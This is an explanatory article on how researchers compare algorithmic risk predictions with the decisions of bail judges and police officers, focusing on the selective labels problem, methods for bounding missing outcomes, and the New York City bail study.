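# Comparing algorithmic and human decisions on bail and stop-and-frisk

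## Bail hearings, street stops and the missing outcomes

In American bail hearings and street stops, officials act on guesses about strangers. At a bail hearing, a judge guesses what an arrested person would do if released, and uses that to decide whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. A police officer who has stopped someone decides whether to pat the person down based on a guess about whether they have a weapon. Officials make very large numbers of these decisions, and courts and police departments keep records of them. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have used those records to study whether a formula fitted to past cases would guess better than the officials do.

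"Algorithm" in this research means anything that estimates risk from a person's recorded details, including very simple methods. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use, is a points score built from nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk prediction, concludes that most instruments now in use are of this older statistical kind and that courts and parole boards rarely use machine learning. Researchers who simulate a better decision maker often do use it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the main study of bail in New York City, used the records of 758,027 defendants and a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Findings about that algorithm do not automatically apply to the PSA, or vice versa.

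### What a bail judge decides

Police in the United States make over 10 million arrests a year, according to the FBI count that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. Soon after an arrest, the defendant comes before a judge, who can release them without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or detain them (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The stakes are high for someone who has not been convicted, since the average jail stay in New York City was about two months when Kleinberg and colleagues wrote.

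When a judge sets money bail, the defendant stays in jail unless they can raise the sum. The judge is therefore predicting both how the defendant will behave and how much they can pay. Federal judges may not use a financial condition to keep someone in jail, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. In New York, however, the sum need not be one the defendant can pay, as Zimmerman (2023) explains in *‘A Confusing Mess’*, a Bronx judge's opinion in a shooting case. The defendant in that case could afford $1,200, which Zimmerman thought plainly too little to bring him back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues simplify the bail decision to whether or not the judge releases the defendant.

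A bail hearing does not settle guilt or punishment, and what the judge may consider depends on the jurisdiction. Under *18 USC 3142* (OpenJurist), a federal judge must order detention after finding that no conditions would reasonably assure both the defendant's appearance in court and the safety of other people. Most states also let judges weigh both risks. Studies often combine them as "pretrial misconduct", meaning a failure to appear (a missed court date) or a new arrest before the case ends.

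New York is the exception, and the main study comes from there. Under the text in Justia's *2018 New York Laws* (2018), in force until January 1, 2020, a court using its discretion had to consider what control was "necessary to secure his court attendance when required". A list of factors followed, among them employment, family ties, criminal record and any history of missed court dates. The weight of the evidence and the likely sentence were on the list too, but as matters bearing on whether the defendant would come back. The Center for Court Innovation (2021) describes this focus on attendance as decades old. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose cases date from 2008 to 2013, accordingly trained their New York algorithm to predict failure to appear and nothing else. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges in that study as weighing flight or rearrest, which fits most states but not New York.)

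The legislature has since rewritten the bail law and amended it several times, but the rule about attendance has survived. In *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race*, Fanelli (2026) reported in October that federal courts and nearly all states let judges consider a serious risk to community safety, but New York does not. Zimmerman complains that judges there must now look at a defendant's history with guns and the harm alleged in the charge while pretending that these matter only for attendance. Judges between 2008 and 2013 probably gave safety some weight too. If so, an algorithm could beat them on attendance while doing worse on something else they cared about, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias.

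A judge has the charges and the prior record on paper, and in some places staff interview the defendant about work and living circumstances. The judge also sees the defendant, usually in the clothes he or she wore at the arrest, and can observe how the person behaves. New York judges were given a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, with items such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The human decisions in the New York comparison were therefore made by judges who already had a simple score.

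### What a police officer decides

Stop-and-frisk involves two decisions, and the legal test for each goes back to the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling in *Terry v. Ohio*. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, an officer may stop a person on reasonable suspicion that the person has committed a crime, and may frisk the person on a reasonable belief that he or she is armed. EBSCO's *Terry v. Ohio* notes that reasonable suspicion is enough without the warrant or probable cause that the Fourth Amendment typically requires. The opinion, *Terry v. Ohio (1968) 392 U.S. 1*, recounts how the trial court distinguished a frisk of the outer clothing for weapons from a full search for evidence of crime.

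The second step suits statistical study because the legal ground for a frisk is a weapon, and officers record the weapons they find. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, analysed 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They estimated the probability that frisking each person would turn up a weapon, using what officers had recorded about the stop, including the behaviour that caught their attention. They were studying racial disparity, but the same estimate can also be used as an alternative to the officer's judgement.

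### The outcome nobody sees

The same four variables describe both settings. *X* is the recorded features of a case, such as age, charge and prior record, or the place and stated reason of a stop. *Z* is the unobservables, which the judge or officer can see but the algorithm's data do not record. *D* is the decision, with *D* = 1 when the official takes the more intrusive option (detaining or frisking) and *D* = 0 otherwise. *Y* is the outcome that would follow if the judge released the defendant or the officer frisked the pedestrian. For bail in New York, *Y* = 1 means the defendant would fail to appear. For a frisk, *Y* = 1 means the officer would find a weapon. Some authors use other letters, such as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who write *U* for the unobservables.

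*Y* is what a defendant would do if released, so every defendant has one, including those in jail. But someone in jail has no chance to skip court, so no court file contains that person's *Y*. Better record-keeping would not help, because the event never took place. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and these labels are selective because the human decision maker's past choices determine which cases have one.

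Outcomes are also missing for frisks, but police learn *Y* when the officer frisks someone, whereas courts learn it when the judge does not detain the defendant.

| | Bail | Frisk |
|---|---|---|
| *D* = 1 | The judge detains | The officer frisks |
| *Y* = 1 | The defendant would fail to appear if released | A frisk would find a weapon |
| Records contain *Y* when | *D* = 0 | *D* = 1 |
| Change that researchers can check | Detaining someone the judge released | Sparing someone the officer frisked |
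| Change that they cannot check | Releasing someone the judge detained | Frisking someone the officer let go |

The last two rows explain a good deal about how researchers design their studies. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same asymmetry while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Where a model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. Where the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record. In bail, likewise, researchers can test an algorithm that is stricter than the judge, and on the street they can test one that frisks fewer people than the officer did. The tests that would interest a reformer of bail most, those of an algorithm that lets more people go, are the hard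 ones. (Stop records have a further gap, since they contain nothing at all about people whom officers never stopped.)

The bail column is slightly less accurate for money bail. Jung and colleagues point out that a bail requirement reduces the risk of flight without removing it, because some defendants pay and then miss court. A study that treats "set bail" as the intrusive decision will therefore have some outcomes for both decisions. The table is accurate when the intrusive decision is outright detention, or when the decision is whether to release the defendant.

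### A thousand defendants with the same record

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records (the same *X*), so an algorithm has to give them all the same score. But 200 of them show some cue that only the judge sees. If the judge released everyone, 60% of those 200 would fail to appear, compared with 15% of the other 800. The judge reads the cue correctly and detains the 200.

The court's data now contain 800 released defendants, of whom 120, or 15%, failed to appear. If the judge had released everyone, 240 would have failed to appear: those 120 and another 120 among the 200 in jail. An analyst trying to estimate that total has no outcomes for the 200, but they look exactly like the 800 in the data. The analyst might therefore assume that they would fail to appear at the same rate, which gives a total of 150. This method of filling in a missing outcome from people who look alike in the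 data is called imputation.

In symbols, the failure rate for everyone with record *X* is a weighted average of two rates:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0) × Pr(*D* = 0 | *X*) + Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1) × Pr(*D* = 1 | *X*)

With the numbers above, that is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.24. The data supply every term except the 0.60, which the analyst has replaced with 0.15. The error is proportionally larger when estimating how many more court dates would be missed if the 200 were freed. Imputation gives 30, when the true number is 120.

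The judge could also be wrong about the 200 jailed defendants. If the judge jailed them for how they dress, and they would fail at 15% like everybody else, the cue is worthless. The imputed figure of 150 failures is then right, and the judge has jailed 200 people who were no riskier than the rest. If the 200 would fail at only 5%, the judge has read the cue backwards. The true total is then 130, and imputation overstates how many failures release would lead to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a separate term, noise, for influences such as a defendant's demeanour or a judge's fatigue that sway a decision but carry little or no information about the outcome. The court's file can't show whether a cue is noise or a real signal, because it records the same 800 releases, 120 failures and 200 missing outcomes whichever is true.

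These numbers are invented but close to New York's. In Kleinberg and colleagues' data, 73.6% of defendants were released before their cases ended, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The outcome is missing for the defendants who were not released, about one in four.

Without further assumptions, an analyst can conclude only that between 120 and 320 of the 1,000 would fail to appear, depending on whether none or all of the 200 would. Narrowing that range requires either an assumption about *Z* or more information. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses the difference between lenient and strict judges who hear similar cases.

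### Why a good accuracy score does not settle it

Developers of risk tools usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who failed to appear than to a randomly chosen one who came to court, with a tie counting as half. A tool that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The measure is popular because it does not depend on where anyone draws the line between "high risk" and "low risk". The plain percentage of correct predictions can badly mislead. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a useless tool that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time.

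Pretrial tools tend to have AUCs in the middle of the range. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six of them. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm had an AUC of 0.707 on New York defendants whom judges had released, so it correctly ranked about 71 of every 100 pairs of defendants with different outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues insist that this figure does not show whether the algorithm would decide better than a judge. The calculation uses the algorithm's scores and the defendants' outcomes, but not the judge's own ranking of defendants. They imagine a place where judges release half of all defendants. If everyone the judges detain is riskier than everyone they release, even an algorithm with a very high AUC cannot improve on their decisions. But if the judges release people at random, an algorithm with a low AUC can.

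An AUC for released people also describes a group that judges picked, partly based on *Z*. In the example of the 1,000, an algorithm that predicted a 15% risk would look perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rate matched the observed one, because 15% of the released defendants did fail. Its prediction would still be nine percentage points too low for all 1,000. Selection can also hide real patterns. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example when discussing a 2007 article by Bushway and Smith on how predictable criminal behaviour is. If young offenders are riskier, but judges send all of them to a programme that sharply cuts their risk, age may appear in the data to have little to do with offending.

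### Three questions about a risk tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into studies of whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the human, and whether it helps the human decide.

Validation studies answer the first. Researchers run the tool over past cases and compare its scores with what happened, and the AUC belongs here.

The second question requires a comparison with human decisions, which selective labels make difficult. Some researchers use court or police records and look for a natural experiment, such as shifts and rotas that send similar defendants to different judges. Others give volunteers the same written cases as the algorithm. These researchers can avoid missing outcomes by choosing cases whose outcomes they know, but a volunteer with a short list of relevant facts is in a very different position from a judge in a courtroom.

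For the third question, the human makes the final decision and can override the tool. The cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials in which judges see the score in some cases and not in others. Other studies run similar experiments with volunteers in a laboratory, or compare courts before and after they adopted a score. Liu and colleagues warn that courts often adopt scores during other reforms, which makes the score's own effect difficult to isolate.

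A favorable answer to one question does not guarantee a favorable answer to the next. A tool can predict well and still do no better than judges, who have access to *Z*. It can also predict better than judges but change nothing because they ignore it. A score that predicts less accurately than the judge overall might still improve the judge's decisions if it is right in the cases the judge gets wrong.

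## What can be inferred when outcomes are missing

Every proposal to decide bail by formula includes a release rule, which uses a defendant's record *X* to determine who goes home and who stays in jail. Let *R* = 1 when the rule would detain someone and *R* = 0 when it would release them, matching the *D* that records the judge's decision. The rule's failure rate is the share of all defendants whom it would release and who would then miss court. It has two parts:

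Pr(*R* = 0, *Y* = 1) = Pr(*R* = 0, *D* = 0, *Y* = 1) + Pr(*R* = 0, *D* = 1, *Y* = 1)

The people a rule would release fall into two groups. The first is those the judge also released, and court files contain their outcomes. The second is those the judge jailed. An analyst can count them but doesn't know how many would have missed court. Contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoids the second group by starting with a lenient judge's decisions and only adding detentions. For any rule that frees people whom judges held, the analyst has to estimate or assume the missing outcomes.

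Money bail changes this slightly, because some outcomes are recorded both when judges set bail and when they release defendants without it. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that the outcome under the rule's decision is then missing whenever the rule and the judge disagree, whichever is stricter.

### Filling in from people who look alike

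Imputation assumes that jailed and released defendants with the same *X* would behave alike, an assumption statisticians call ignorability or the absence of unmeasured confounding. An analyst can apply it by fitting a regression to the released defendants, matching each jailed defendant to similar released ones, or giving extra weight to released defendants whose records resemble those of jailed defendants. None of these techniques corrects for relevant information that the judge saw but the file leaves out.

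Imputation also requires that judges released some defendants with each kind of record, a condition known as positivity. If judges jail everyone charged with a certain crime, a regression will still produce a risk estimate for those people, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

Imputation can underestimate the total number of failures, as in the example of the 1,000 defendants, and it can also rank groups incorrectly by risk. Jung, Feller and colleagues describe a court whose data record only whether a defendant is young or old, while judges also consider gender. Young men are the riskiest group, so judges demand bail from them and release everyone else. If young men would miss court 50% of the time, young women 10% and older people 20%, and there are equal numbers of young men and women, then young people overall would miss court 30% of the time, more often than older people.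 But the only young people released are women, so an algorithm trained on released defendants would rate young people as safer and recommend releasing them while holding older people.

Jung, Feller and colleagues doubt that such reversals are common in practice. If imputation understates everyone's risk by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, and a rule that detains the riskiest 10% still detains the same people. They show, in theory and on synthetic data, that under certain conditions a rule built on biased estimates can perform nearly as well as the best possible rule. Even then, a court's forecast of how many people will miss court under the rule could be inaccurate.

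The choice of how to fill in missing outcomes can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. The records give outcomes even for defendants who were denied bail, but nearly all of them are marked as having appeared because they were in jail. Only 0.01% of cases are marked as failures, typically after something like an escape or a death. Steging and Zbiegień call the outcome labels for these defendants indeterminate, along with those for defendants who had not paid their bail. They then prepared the training data in five ways.

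| Treatment of jailed defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded "appeared" | All would have come to court if released |
| Change the record to "failed to appear" | None would have come to court if released |
| Leave them out | The released are like a random sample of everyone |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to released defendants who had a low chance of release | The file contains every factor that influenced release, and everyone had some chance of it |
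| Copy outcomes from the most similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour |

They trained three kinds of model on each version of the data: a logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. The predictions depended more on how jailed defendants were handled than on the kind of model. The exception was reweighting, which gave almost the same predictions as leaving the jailed defendants out. This is unsurprising, because in both cases the models learn only from released defendants and the same recorded features.

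A developer could not have picked the best treatment of missing outcomes by checking accuracy on cases with known outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. On cases with reliable outcomes, every combination of model and treatment scored between 9.8 and 11.5. The tools performed about equally poorly on these cases, yet they gave different predictions for the same people. The study can't establish which treatment comes closest to the truth, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Steging and Zbiegień also object on legal grounds that a defendant can't readily challenge an imputed failure to appear, because he has no way to show what he would have done if released.

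They consider the first two treatments in the table questionable for prediction, but suggest that they could serve as lower and upper bounds.

### Bounds from the data alone

If an analyst assumes nothing about the people in jail, the number of failures among the 1,000 defendants could be from 120 to 320, or 12% to 32%. Statisticians call the two ends of this range worst-case bounds.

For any release rule, the gap between the bounds equals the share of defendants whom the judge jailed but the rule would free, here 200 in 1,000. More data of the same kind would make each bound more precise, but the bounds would still be 20 percentage points apart. The gap is smaller for rules that stay close to what judges already do, so worst-case bounds are most informative about modest reforms.

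The bounds are wide in real data too. Jung, Feller and colleagues used 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office, which reached court between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed court. They set bail for the other 31%, of whom 9% missed court. If judges had released everyone without bail, the share missing court could have been anywhere from 10% to 41%. The defendants who were released without bail account for about 10% (0.69 × 0.15), and those who had bail set could add between 0 and 31 percentage points. If we assume, reasonably, that having to pay bail never makes someone more likely to miss court, then everyone who missed court despite bail would also have missed it without bail. This raises the lower bound to 13%, but the upper bound, which would concern a cautious court more, stays at 41%.

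Comparing judges who hear similar cases can narrow, from both ends, the range for how many defendants would miss court if all were released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) includes bounds of this kind. Suppose that the judge in the example, who jails 200 of every 1,000 defendants, shares a rota with a colleague who jails only 50. The colleague releases 950 people, and 210 of them miss court. If all 1,000 were released, between 210 and 260 would miss court. The rota gives both judges similar defendants on average, so the same range applies to the first judge's cases, replacing the range of 120 to 320 that the first judge's data alone allowed.

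This doesn't require the lenient judge to be any good at spotting risk, or the two judges to agree about who is dangerous. It does require that their defendants really are alike, and that at least one judge is very lenient. If the most lenient judge in a courthouse jails 30% of defendants, the range may still be 30 percentage points wide. (Some researchers go further and extrapolate to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.)

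### Limiting how different the jailed defendants can be

Sensitivity analysis covers the possibilities between imputation and the worst-case bounds. The analyst assumes a limit on how much jailed and released defendants with the same record can differ, works out the consequences, and then varies the limit to see whether the conclusion still holds.

Rambachan and colleagues give a general framework for this. In one version, the analyst limits a ratio, written Γ (gamma), which is the failure rate that jailed defendants would have if released, divided by the failure rate of released defendants with the same record. The failure rate for everyone with record *X* is then

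Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0) × [1 + (Γ − 1) × Pr(*D* = 1 | *X*)]

In the example, 15% of the released defendants failed and the judge jailed 20% of all defendants. If the jailed defendants are at most twice as risky as the released defendants, the failure rate if everyone were released is at most 0.15 × (1 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.18, or 180 failures per 1,000. Other values of Γ give the results below.

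| Γ | Failure rate of the 200 if released | Failures among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120 |
| 1/3 | 5% | 130 |
| 1 | 15% | 150 |
| 2 | 30% | 180 |
| 4 | 60% | 240 |
| 6.67 | 100% | 320 |

The row with Γ = 1 gives the result of imputation, and the first and last rows give the worst-case bounds. The row with Γ = 4 gives the true value in the original example, where the judge correctly read a cue that was missing from the data. An analyst who was confident that Γ was at most 2 would have excluded that value.

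The data contain no information about which row is right, so the limit has to come from somewhere else. One option is to work backwards from an acceptable result. Suppose a county would accept releasing everyone if no more than 200 of the 1,000 missed court. Then up to 80 of the 200 people in jail could miss court, a rate of 40%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 2.67. The county can ask people who know its courts whether judges could plausibly pick out defendants who are 2.67 times as risky as others with identical files. Rambachan and colleagues call such a tipping point a "breakdown" level. They used one to study personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They reported how strong the unobserved differences between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be for that gap in accuracy to disappear.

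Many older methods instead cap how much a hidden factor could change the odds that a judge detains someone. Rambachan and colleagues think this cap is harder to reason about when people like judges or doctors made the decisions, and they show that such caps imply particular limits on Γ anyway. Their argument is convincing for bail, because a court official may have some sense of how often jailed defendants would miss court if released, but is unlikely to have a view about the odds ratio of detention.

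Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, object that existing methods focus on worst-case changes to the assumptions. They propose weighting possible changes using evidence about how likely they are.

### A bail rule with two features

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) set out to design rules that a busy official could apply without a computer. Their bail rule uses only the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates. Each adds a few points to a score, and the judge releases anyone who scores below a cut-off. On the nonviolent cases from 2010 to 2015 described above, the rule substantially outperformed the judges and did about as well as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used every feature in the file. They also found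 that simple rules could match complex models in 22 areas of decision making.

Complexity therefore does not seem to explain why algorithms beat judges in this research. But a two-feature rule would free some people on whom judges had imposed bail, so the comparison with judges depends on how the analyst fills in the missing outcomes. When the study first circulated in 2017, it included a sensitivity check based on a method that Rosenbaum and Rubin published in 1983. The check supposes that each defendant either has or lacks some hidden trait. The analyst then chooses four numbers:

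- how common the trait is
- how much it raises the odds that the judge sets bail
- how much it raises the odds of missing court after release without bail
- how much it raises the odds of missing court when the judge does set bail

The analyst tries many combinations and reports the lowest and highest resulting failure rates. The study suggested two ranges. In the milder one, 10% to 90% of defendants could have the trait, and it could double each of the odds. In the more extreme one, it could triple them.

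A year later, Jung, Feller and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the simple rule, found problems with this check. They used the real cases to build synthetic ones in which they knew what each defendant would do under either decision. Then they hid most of the recorded features, leaving only age, age and gender, or age, gender and past missed court dates. The range from the 2017 method often failed to contain the true failure rate. Its width was also about the same however much they hid, so an analyst would have to adjust it by hand for every dataset.

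Their replacement is a Bayesian method that gives each defendant an unknown number representing everything the judge saw that isn't in the file, and estimates how that number affects both the decision and the outcome. It averages over the possibilities, giving more weight to those that fit the data. On the same synthetic cases, its ranges contained the true failure rates and narrowed when fewer features were hidden.

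In the real cases, the Bayesian ranges differed from the imputation estimates in the direction one would expect if judges know something useful. Policies that released almost everyone led to more failures than imputation predicted, because the defendants judges had required bail from were riskier than their records suggested. The ranges also widened as policies differed more from the judges' decisions. Even so, some policies released more defendants than the judges did and had a lower overall failure rate.

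That is better evidence against the judges than imputation alone, although these policies came from a regression on all the recorded features, not the two-feature rule itself. The evidence still depends on the model. The hidden traits in the synthetic test were ordinary items from a court file, and a judge's impression of someone's sincerity may work quite differently. The data alone also cannot determine how much the unknown number matters, so some of the precision must come from the equations the researchers chose. They report that their choice of priors (the starting beliefs in a Bayesian analysis) made little difference, so the main remaining doubt is about the form of the equations.

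### Inferring what the judge saw

Judges' decisions contain clues about what the judges saw. If a judge who releases almost everyone jails a defendant with an unremarkable record, there was probably something alarming about that defendant. The same decision from a strict judge is much weaker evidence of this.

Two hypothetical judges each see 1,000 defendants like those in the example, of whom 200 show a worrying cue. The strict judge jails all 200 and another 200 without the cue, so 37.5% of those jailed would be expected to miss court if released (the average of 60% for those with the cue and 15% for those without). The lenient judge jails 100 people, 90 of whom have the cue, so the expected rate is 55.5%. An analyst who knew these proportions could assign different risks to two jailed defendants with identical files if different judges had jailed them.

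In practice the analyst has to estimate the proportions. One way is to write two equations, one for the probability that the judge releases the defendant and one for the probability that a released defendant comes to court. Both depend on *X* and on a single hidden number *Z*, which follows a bell curve. In this model, judges differ in leniency but all give the same weight to *X* and *Z*. After fitting the equations to past cases, the analyst estimates each detained defendant's *Z* from the decision to detain, then uses *Z* to estimate the missing outcome.

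Judges may well differ in more than leniency. One might care a lot about a defendant's manner and another about whether relatives came to the hearing. A more serious limitation is that the standard version of this model requires *Z* to act in the same direction in both equations. Whatever makes judges more willing to release a defendant must also make that person more likely to return, or at worst have almost no effect. The model needs some such restriction to produce an answer, but this one rules out the possibility that judges misread a cue and favor release because of something that makes defendants less likely to return. A comparison between judges and algorithms should be able to detect that error.

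Economists have used pairs of equations like this since the 1970s, mostly for outcomes such as wages that can take many values. In *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025) adapt the approach to yes-or-no outcomes and large numbers of recorded features, and apply it to data on police stops. They do not assume a bell curve, and they allow the hidden influences on the decision and on the outcome to be related in any way. But they do assume that these influences are unrelated to the recorded features. In a bail court, that would mean judges could not have better private information about repeat defendants they recognise than about people they have never seen.

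### Cases on which the experts agree

If judges disagree about similar defendants, some are released and their outcomes are observed, but if all judges detain them, even the more lenient judges' cases provide no outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose trusting the experts in these cases. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is possible because the records contain every decision. If the predicted probability of the decision that would have revealed the outcome is below 5%, they treat the experts' prediction as the outcome. For bail, this would mean recording "would fail to appear" for kinds of defendants whom almost no judge releases. They can then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way, which still assumes that the records contain all relevant information.

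One test of adding experts' labels to the data used calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. A call worker decides whether a referral deserves investigation. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. Adding the labels made no difference to overall accuracy in the real data, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss.

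De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to dismiss them. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and using the workers' labels fixed the problem. Testing on investigated calls alone would not have revealed the model's poor performance, which is a useful warning about validation. The result is weak evidence for trusting experts, though, because the researchers had made the workers correct by design.

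Experts may agree for reasons other than expertise. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address the problem that usually only one expert sees each case. They check whether a prediction of what experts would do rests on the past decisions of many workers or just a few, which can reveal when an apparent consensus is one person's habit. They acknowledge that this check cannot distinguish shared knowledge from shared prejudice, and that the data alone cannot show which it is.

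The method is also difficult to apply to bail because judges sometimes detain people because the law requires it, without predicting whether they would come to court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. Recording a failure to appear in such cases would treat a legal rule as evidence of how the person would have behaved. The method also assumes that judges are right whenever they all agree, so it is of little use for finding out whether they make mistakes.

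### Comparing a rule with a judge directly

A court considering a new rule may only need to know whether the rule would do better than its judges, not exactly how well it would perform. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison can be easier to make than an estimate of the rule's own performance. When the rule and the judge would make the same decision about someone, they are either both right or both wrong. Even if the outcome is unknown, that case adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

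In a different hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, with varied records, the judge and the rule each detain 200 people, and 150 of these are the same people. A decision is correct if it releases someone who would come to court or detains someone who would not. In the table, *f* and *g* are the unknown numbers who would fail to appear.

| | Defendants | Would fail to appear | Judge correct | Rule correct |
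|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 750 | 100 | 650 | 650 |
| Judge releases, rule detains | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Judge detains, rule releases | 50 | *f* | *f* | 50 − *f* |
| Both detain | 150 | *g* | *g* | *g* |

Comparing the judge and the rule row by row gives a range for their difference that is a quarter as wide as the one from bounding each separately, without any new assumption. Separately, the judge makes between 680 and 880 correct decisions and the rule between 670 and 870, which would put the rule anywhere from 210 decisions worse to 190 better. Those extremes are impossible because they require *g* to be 0 for one and 150 for the other, when both are deciding about the same 150 people. Subtracting row by row removes *g* and leaves a difference of 40 − 2*f*. Since *f* is between 0 and 50, the rule is between 60 decisions worse and 40 better.

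The range still includes zero, so the court needs a limit on *f*, the number of the 50 people newly released by the rule who would miss court. The rule makes more correct decisions than the judge if *f* is below 20. If released defendants with similar records miss court 15% of the time, and the 50 are one to two times as likely to do so, then *f* is between 7.5 and 15, and the rule makes 10 to 25 more correct decisions. If they are four times as likely, *f* is 30 and the judge makes 20 more. Guerdan and colleagues designed their method to work with many kinds of assumption, including limits on the effect of hidden factors and comparisons between decision makers who see similar cases.

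Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a health care programme for people with complex needs. The doctors had already seen an algorithm's score, and the researchers tested whether the score alone would have done better. They compared the two policies by the share of patients turned away who did not need the programme. Under their assumptions, the algorithm alone did worse than the doctors with the algorithm in every group they examined except white patients under 65. Calculating a separate range for each policy and subtracting one from the other gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The records were a synthetic version of real ones, released to protect privacy, so the researchers do not present this as a verdict on the actual programme. In their simulations with small samples, the narrower range produced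 by their method was more likely to miss the true difference.

How much the cancellation helps depends on the measure of success. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it gives no improvement when the measure is the share of selected cases that have the outcome, which in bail is the failure rate among released defendants. The judges' failure rate is already known exactly, so all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from defendants whom the judges jailed but the rule would release, and none of it cancels.

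## The New York City bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues published their study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, a year after circulating it as a working paper. Its two main results assume that an algorithm decides every New York case itself. The algorithm would reduce failures to appear by 24.7% if it released as many defendants as the judges did, or it could detain 41.9% fewer people if it allowed as many failures to appear as the judges did. The abstract of the 2017 version gives these figures as 24.8% and 42.0%, and the more detailed figures that follow come from that version.

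In that simulation, the algorithm releases people whom judges had jailed, so both results depend partly on imputed outcomes. A narrower comparison in the study uses only recorded outcomes, so it is better evidence that judges make mistakes.

The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for whatever they trained the algorithm to predict, which in New York is failure to appear in court. The abstract's claim that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter therefore refers to missed court dates, although the simulated rule also lowered rearrests.

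### The records and the model

Kleinberg and colleagues started with 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Almost half never reached a decision about release, mostly because police issued a ticket with a court date or the court ended the case at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants. The researchers set aside 203,338 of them to analyse only when the paper was final, so that they could not adjust their methods to fit those cases. The 2017 results, including the release rate of 73.6% and the failure rate of 15.2%, come from the other 554,689.

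The algorithm used only about fifty variables, covering the defendant's age, most serious current charge and criminal record, including past missed court dates. It had no information on race, employment or family. Judges evidently consider the criminal record too, since the people they detained had missed an average of 4.3 court dates, compared with 1.3 for the people they released.

The researchers trained the model only on released defendants. To decide how complex its decision trees should be, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the training data and checked it on the remaining fifth. A more complex model fits its training data better, but past some point it predicts new cases worse. They measured the AUC of 0.707 on a separate test set.

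A logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, flagged noticeably different people from those the decision trees flagged. Only 30.6% of the cases that the trees placed in the riskiest 1% were also in the regression's riskiest 1%. Released defendants flagged only by the trees failed to appear 54.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those flagged only by the regression. The two methods' riskiest quarters overlapped much more. The trees' overall gain over judges was 25% larger than the regression's, so the regression, which long predates machine learning, would have delivered about four-fifths of the trees' gain.

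### The riskiest one per cent

Judges released more than 90% of the defendants the algorithm rated low-risk and a smaller share as predicted risk rose, so the judges and the algorithm agreed to a considerable extent. They disagreed most about the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

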